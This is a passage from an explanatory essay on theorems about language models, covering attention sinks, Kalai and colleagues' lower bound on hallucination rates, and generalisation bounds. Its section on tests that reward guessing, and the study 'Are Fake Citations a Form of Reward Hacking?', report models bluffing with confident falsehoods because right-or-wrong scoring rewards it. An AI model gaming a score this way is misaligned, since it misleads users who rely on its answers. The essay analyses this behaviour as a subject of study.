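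Neither the theorem nor these theories of training identify which parts of a particular model build a sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama 2-7B, the weight on the first token jumps around layer 2, just as the numbers representing that token become very large. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the parts involved in GPT-2 by changing them one at a time. Tokens in the second half of a sequence gave the first position an average weight of 0.56. Erasing the first token's identity left the weight unchanged, but replacing its position signal with the second token's cut the weight to 0.02. Removing a learned constant from the head's scoring cut it to 0.25.

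Other architectures lack one or another of these parts and still have sinks. Ran-Milo suggests that the theorem helps explain this, since training may find different ways to build a sink if the task requires one. If so, the theorem identifies what these different systems have in common, as the topological argument did for double pendulums. This explanation depends on the heads in those systems having to switch off, which researchers have tested directly in only a few cases.

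## Lower bounds on how often language models state falsehoods

Ran-Milo proved that every accurate model of a certain kind must contain an attention sink. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that language models of a certain kind must sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they output plausible falsehoods. The core of the paper is a lower bound on how often this happens, although the title suggests an explanation of why it happens.

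In one example, from May 2025, they asked three chatbots for the title of co-author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None searched the web, and all three gave the wrong title and year.

| Source | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
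| Llama | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| The dissertation | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

### From judging statements to generating them

The lower bound concerns base models. Developers produce a base model through pretraining, in which the model learns the patterns of a huge collection of text. They then turn it into a chatbot through post-training.

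Kalai and colleagues connect two tasks, generating valid statements and classifying statements as valid or invalid. They show that a base model can be used to classify statements, and that the classifications are accurate if the model rarely generates falsehoods. So if no method could classify statements accurately from the training data, a base model trained on that data must generate falsehoods.

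To make this precise, take a finite set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are false, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. The judge faces a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are false statements picked at random. It accepts a statement if the base model would generate it with a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. If J is the share of wrong judgements, then

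error rate ≥ 2J − V/E − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the base model generates a falsehood. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the training distribution gives them.

The proof treats the two kinds of wrong judgement separately:

1. Suppose the judge accepts a false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E. Such statements therefore add at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the judging errors.
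2. Suppose the judge rejects some valid statements, and these have a total probability of r in the training text. They make up r/2 of the test. The model must give the rejected statements, valid and false together, a total probability of at least r − δ. The valid ones can take up at most V/E of this, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest, at least r − δ − V/E, goes to falsehoods.
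3. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

A more general version, for models that answer questions, replaces V/E with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of false answers to any question.

Kalai and colleagues claim that the same statistical factors cause both falsehoods and misclassifications. This is more careful than their statement that hallucinations "originate simply as errors in binary classification", which makes the misclassifications sound like the cause. The classifier is the base model with a threshold, so the same probabilities produce both kinds of error. The inequality also lets us reason in the other direction and infer from a calibrated model's low rate of falsehoods that it classifies well, just as we can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow.

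One such factor is a model too simple for its task. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, chooses each word based only on the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of". It can't match "her mind" to the first and "his mind" to the second, so if both beginnings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. A related theorem in the paper gives this bound and doesn't require calibration. It also largely explains a single error, because it identifies what the model lacks, which is a longer context.

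Another factor is information that the training data don't contain. No change to the model's design can supply that.

### Birthdays that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that depends mainly on a count. They assume that each question's correct answer was drawn at random from a list, independently of the other answers, and that the training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". Birthdays in a fixed format nearly fit these assumptions.

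Let N be the number of training examples, and let s be the share of them that answer a question which no other example answers. Let m be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Then, whatever the learning algorithm,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%, which allows for an unlucky sample of training data or an unlucky set of facts.

Suppose a corpus consists of statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of the statements are about someone whose birthday is stated only once. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The table assumes perfect calibration (δ = 0). Its last column comes from a companion theorem, which shows that some efficient, calibrated learning algorithm keeps its error rate below the figure shown, again with probability at least 99%.

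| Statements in the corpus | Correction for sample size (percentage points) | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Error rate that some calibrated algorithm stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 | None | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 4.2 | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% | 20.1% |

With 10,000 statements, the correction is far larger than the 20% it is subtracted from, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee becomes positive only at about 330,000 statements, and at 100 million it is close to the full 20%. Any miscalibration is also subtracted from these figures, so a δ of 0.05 would lower the guarantee for a million statements from 7.7% to 2.7%.

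A model need not make mistakes about birthdays it has seen only once. The algorithm in the companion theorem memorises every birthday in the corpus and errs only on people whose birthdays are not in it.

The statements that appear only once matter because they indicate how many people are missing from the corpus. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus doesn't give that person's birthday. The next question from the same distribution should therefore have roughly a 20% chance of being about somebody new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Like Salmon's barometer, the share of single mentions gives us good reason to expect errors, but the missing information explains them.

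Since the training data don't depend on an unseen person's birthday, we can treat the date in the proof as if it were picked at random after training, so no algorithm can do better than guessing.

### Abstention, lookup tables and calibration

A model can avoid the bound by declining to answer. The table applies the general bound to one question about an unseen person and shows three ways a base model might respond. In this example, the training text always states a date, and "I don't know" counts as valid.

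| Response | δ | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every date with equal probability | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always 1 January, which is wrong | 1 | None | 100% |
| Always "I don't know" | 1 | None | 0% |

The second and third models have the same δ, but one is always wrong and the other never is. Poor calibration removes the lower bound without making a model more truthful.

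Kalai and colleagues give further examples of models that never err. One repeats random passages from an error-free training set. Another answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Pretraining aims to produce a good model of the language in the training data, and neither of these is one. A model that matched the training distribution exactly would be calibrated and free of errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data.

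They give a good reason to expect real base models to have a small δ, though they do not prove it. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the training text. If the model gave the accepted statements too little or too much probability in total, scaling their probabilities up or down together would improve its score. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore have made it by the end of training. A published test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions supports this, since the base model's confidence matched how often it was right. The match was worse after post-training with reinforcement learning.

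The theorem makes hallucination inevitable only for base models that are close to calibrated and lack enough of the relevant information. This supports Kalai and colleagues' reply to several writers who had argued that hallucination is inevitable, which is that the claim is true only of base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, lists inevitability as a misconception because models can abstain.

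### What the bound leaves open about the three titles

The dissertation example fits the theorem only loosely. The three chatbots had been through post-training, so their δ may be large. Dissertation titles are also far from random. Each wrong title suits a machine learning researcher, and ChatGPT named the right university.

Even for a calibrated base model, the bound applies to the average error rate over many questions, so the model could satisfy it and still give Kalai's title correctly. The bound also doesn't determine which falsehood the model produces. In the birthday setting there is nothing more to explain, because the algorithm behind the companion theorem picks a wrong date by chance. But it is reasonable to ask why ChatGPT's title begins with "Boosting", and counting rare facts in the training text would not help answer that.

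The bound explains why errors of this kind occur at some rate even if every sentence in the training text is true. Without the bound, one might attribute them all to false statements on the internet or a fault in the training program. It also identifies two things that would make a difference, more complete information and worse calibration, so it answers some of Woodward's what-if questions. It gives only a minimum rate, just as the result that a double pendulum has at least four equilibria gives only a minimum number.

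Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested both factors in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once. They then deliberately made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to some training examples. Doing this with 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. This is useful evidence because they changed the calibration instead of only observing it. They also found that the pattern of miscalibration across confidence levels mattered, as well as the amount. That fits the last two rows of the table above, where the same δ goes with opposite results.

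### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining hallucinations on how developers test models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

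Under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best choice. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. This holds for any model, even one that can search the web, when the search doesn't answer the question.

They propose that each question should state a confidence target t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is

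q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. Answering with 95% confidence then earns 0.5 points on average, and answering with 80% confidence loses 1 point. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this, because they doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination can outweigh many tests that reward guessing.

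The mathematics is simple and correct, but it concerns the best strategy for someone taking a test. It helps explain what chatbots do only if developers train and select models to score well on tests like these. That is plausible, and the paper supports it by comparing models with students who bluff in exams. But the paper reports no experiment that trained models under different scoring rules to see whether their behaviour changed. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the work as "entirely theoretical". The argument therefore shows only how scoring could have led to the three wrong titles.

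*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a related criticism. Kalai and colleagues name two contributors to false statements, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but they do not separate the two by experiment. The later study tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer for both kinds of question, but the honest response differs. The paper describes the study as a complement to the theory, not a correction.

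It also says that the theory does not treat hallucination as "a defect that more data removes". This is right about scoring but too strong for the birthday theorem, because the guaranteed minimum rate of falsehoods falls if a smaller share of birthdays appear only once in a larger corpus.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer or decline

Some researchers have looked inside a model for the cause of particular hallucinations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises one such study of the chatbot model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that they could match to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

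They found that the model declines to answer by default, because a group of "can't answer" features is active unless something suppresses it. When the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names and known answers suppress that group, and the model answers "basketball". When the question is about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines.

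The researchers then intervened. When they switched on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model claimed that he plays chess.

The same fault can occur without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any suppression when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

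This account explains an actual output, which the bound cannot do. It identifies a change that would have reversed the outcome, and so explains why the model named a paper instead of declining. It explains less fully why the model named that particular paper. The researchers say the paper was a sensible guess because it is well known in deep learning, the field Karpathy works in.

The three wrong dissertation titles may well have a similar origin, since Kalai is a published researcher whose name the chatbots could have recognised without having learned his dissertation's title. But for now this is another how-possibly explanation, because nobody traced those chatbots as they answered, and other models may not work like Claude 3.5 Haiku.

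The evidence for the tracing is also experimental, unlike a proof. According to Anthropic, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and some of the mechanisms it finds may be artifacts of the tools. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. One intervention, switching on the "unknown name" features, failed to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

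The tracing fits the theorem fairly well. According to the theorem, a model that lacks many facts can avoid errors only by departing from the calibration that pretraining produces. One way to depart from it is to decline to answer by default, and the tracing shows roughly how one chatbot does this and where it goes wrong. Finding the chatbot's overall error rate still requires counting its mistakes, because neither the theorem nor the tracing provides it.

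### Other theorems about hallucination rates

In 2024, Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier, related result: calibrated models must hallucinate, in a setting with no questions and no option to answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) separates two claims in this result. The first is that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate if enough of the facts are missing from its training data. The second is that its hallucination rate is then roughly equal to the probability of encountering a missing fact. The paper strengthens the first claim and adds new lower bounds on the rate.

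In the made-up corpus of a million birthdays, the guaranteed minimum error rate of 7.7% shows that errors must occur. It is a poor guide to how often they occur, because the guaranteed minimum ranges from 0% to 18.0% across the corpora in the table while the share of single mentions stays at 20%.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies hallucination rates in a quite different setting, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced. A "language" here is an infinite set of strings. An adversary picks one language from a known collection. At each step, the adversary reveals a new string from that language, and the algorithm must output a string that the adversary hasn't yet shown. The output counts as a hallucination if it lies outside the language.

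Kleinberg and Mullainathan required the algorithm to eventually stop making errors. They showed that this is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Panigrahi and colleagues allow infinitely many errors and limit only their long-run rate, the share of outputs that are wrong as the number of steps grows. For example, an algorithm that erred at every step whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16, ...) would never stop making errors. But only 1% of its first 10,000 outputs would be wrong, and 0.1% of its first million. This share keeps falling toward zero, so the long-run rate is zero.

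They prove that allowing such errors, even at a rate of zero, lets algorithms handle more collections. For every rate β above 0 and up to 1, there is also a collection that some algorithm can handle with errors at rate β but none can handle at a lower rate. For at least one collection, an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

A low rate in this sense can be misleading, because an algorithm may repeat a few correct strings so often that errors are rare among its outputs but common among its distinct outputs. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study algorithms that are not allowed to repeat an output, and find a similar hierarchy of rates.

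These results prove that errors are unavoidable for some collections of languages, but they don't explain the error rate of any existing model. Such collections have to be uncountable, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually stops making errors on any countable collection. If a computer program can define each language in a collection, the collection is countable, because there are only countably many programs. The setting also has no training distribution, no calibration and no option to abstain. "Hallucination rate" here means the long-run share of steps with errors against an adversary, whereas for Kalai and colleagues it is the probability that a base model generates a falsehood.

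### Upper bounds on average error

Most theorems about error rates in machine learning run in the other direction. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's average error on new cases, given its error on the training cases. A simple version uses the length of the model's description. If a code chosen before training can describe the trained model in C bits, and the N training examples are independent, then with a probability of at least 99%

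error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((C ln 2 + ln 100)/(2N)).

Suppose N is 10 million. A model with 100 million parameters of 16 bits each takes 1.6 billion bits to describe, so the added term is about 7.4, or 740 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, the bound is vacuous. If the model can be compressed to a million bits, the added term falls to about 19 percentage points, and the bound is no longer vacuous.

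For a long time, most bounds for neural networks were vacuous. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed why one common approach, basing the bound only on what a type of network can fit, could not work. They trained standard image classifiers on photographs with random labels, and the networks still learned those labels almost perfectly, although nothing they learned could help with new photographs. Such a bound has to cover these networks too, so it cannot explain why the same type of network does well on new photographs when the labels are correct.

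Restricting a bound to the networks that training tends to produce on real data does not always make it useful. *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs examples in which the trained networks have a low error rate on new cases, but every bound that must hold for all of them at once is close to 100%. In these examples, the standard kind of theorem is too weak to imply the low error rate, let alone explain it.

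Compression has since made meaningful bounds possible for language models. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) trained models in a restricted form that compresses well and obtained an upper limit on their average prediction error that was better than random guessing. The same group later extended such bounds to models with tens of billions of parameters. These bounds explain somewhat more than the older ones, because they give a reason why a model's performance can't be much worse on new text than on its training text. The model's compressed description is too short to store the training text.

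However, these guarantees apply to the compressed models, and they limit errors in predicting the next token, not false statements. A model can predict text very well and still get most unfamiliar birthdays wrong, because dates make up a tiny part of what it has to predict. The same base model can therefore have a low upper bound on its prediction error and a high lower bound on its errors about birthdays.
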